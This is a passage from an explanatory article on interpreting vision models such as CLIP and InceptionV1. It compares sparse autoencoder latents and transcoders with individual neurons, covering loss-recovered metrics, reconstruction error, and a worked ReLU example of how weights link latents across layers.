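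The percentage of loss recovered, which researchers often report, can also hide large differences in the loss itself. On this scale, 0 means deleting the activity and 100 means leaving it intact. Joseph and colleagues report this percentage for SAEs trained on the outputs of CLIP's early MLPs. With the same sparsity penalty, the SAEs for layers 0 and 1 recovered 90 and 91 per cent respectively. But the loss rose by 0.09 at layer 0 and by 1.11 at layer 1, twelve times as much. The percentages are similar because deleting layer 1's MLP output raises the loss so much, from 3.4 to 16.3.

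Those SAEs also show that the first MLP is unusually simple to describe. At layer 0, 57 active latents explained 89 per cent of the variance, while at layers 3 to 5, around 400 explained only 77 or 78 per cent.

A transcoder can reconstruct an early layer well and still harm classification when it replaces that layer. The transcoders of Chatzoudis and colleagues reproduce the first and last MLPs of CLIP best. But when the team substituted them for the MLPs, classification held up best if they replaced later layers or only the class token's values. Replacing several layers in a row lets each one's errors alter the next one's input.

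### Exact weights or cleaner units

Neurons have no reconstruction error, and the network's own weights connect them. In a plain ReLU layer, the sign of a weight also determines the direction of its effect, so raising one neuron's activation cannot lower another's through a positive weight between them.

Connections between latents in successive layers are more complicated because they run through the neurons in between, so a single number can't always describe them. Suppose a latent raises two neurons in the next layer by 1 each, and a latent in that layer reads the first neuron minus the second. If the ReLU leaves both neurons active, the effects cancel. If only the first is active, the earlier latent raises the later one by 1, and if only the second is active, the earlier latent lowers the later one by 1.

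This advantage of neurons is greatest in the early layers, where only a few layers of weights separate a neuron from the pixels. It allowed researchers to rebuild InceptionV1's curve detectors by hand. A comparable circuit of SAE latents has to include an error term at each layer, as the residual replacement model does.

The usual reply is that an exact weight is of little use if nobody can say what it connects. Take the two-neuron layer again, and add a neuron in the next layer that computes

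$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2 - 4)$$

A car front at strength 5 gives (3, 4), and the new neuron outputs 1. A cat face or a dog snout at strength 5 gives a total of −1 or 0, and the neuron outputs 0. The new neuron therefore detects cars, but someone who had labelled the first two neurons "cat face" and "dog snout" would conclude from its weights that it detects cats and dogs.

Multiplying the weights by the three dictionary elements gives 0.6 for cat faces, 0.8 for dog snouts and 1.0 for car fronts. This shows the connection that couldn't be seen from the neuron labels, but the other two remain even with cleaner units, because the directions overlap. The threshold of 4 is needed to see that those two have no effect on their own at this strength.

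How much the reply matters depends on how many of a layer's neurons are polysemantic. Where nearly all are clear, an SAE adds error and complicates the connections for little gain. Where many have several meanings, exact weights between them explain little. For a layer with only a few unclear neurons, such as neuron 44 in conv2d1, one can combine the two approaches. If a neuron in the next layer has incoming weights *w* and bias *c*, its total before the ReLU is

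$$w\cdot x + c = \sum_i z_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + w\cdot b + w\cdot e + c$$

Each product *w*·*d*ᵢ is the exact weight from a latent to a neuron, and *w*·*e* is the part of the neuron's input that the SAE leaves unexplained. A researcher can use latents to interpret the unclear layer, use individual neurons to interpret the next one, and measure this unexplained part for every image.
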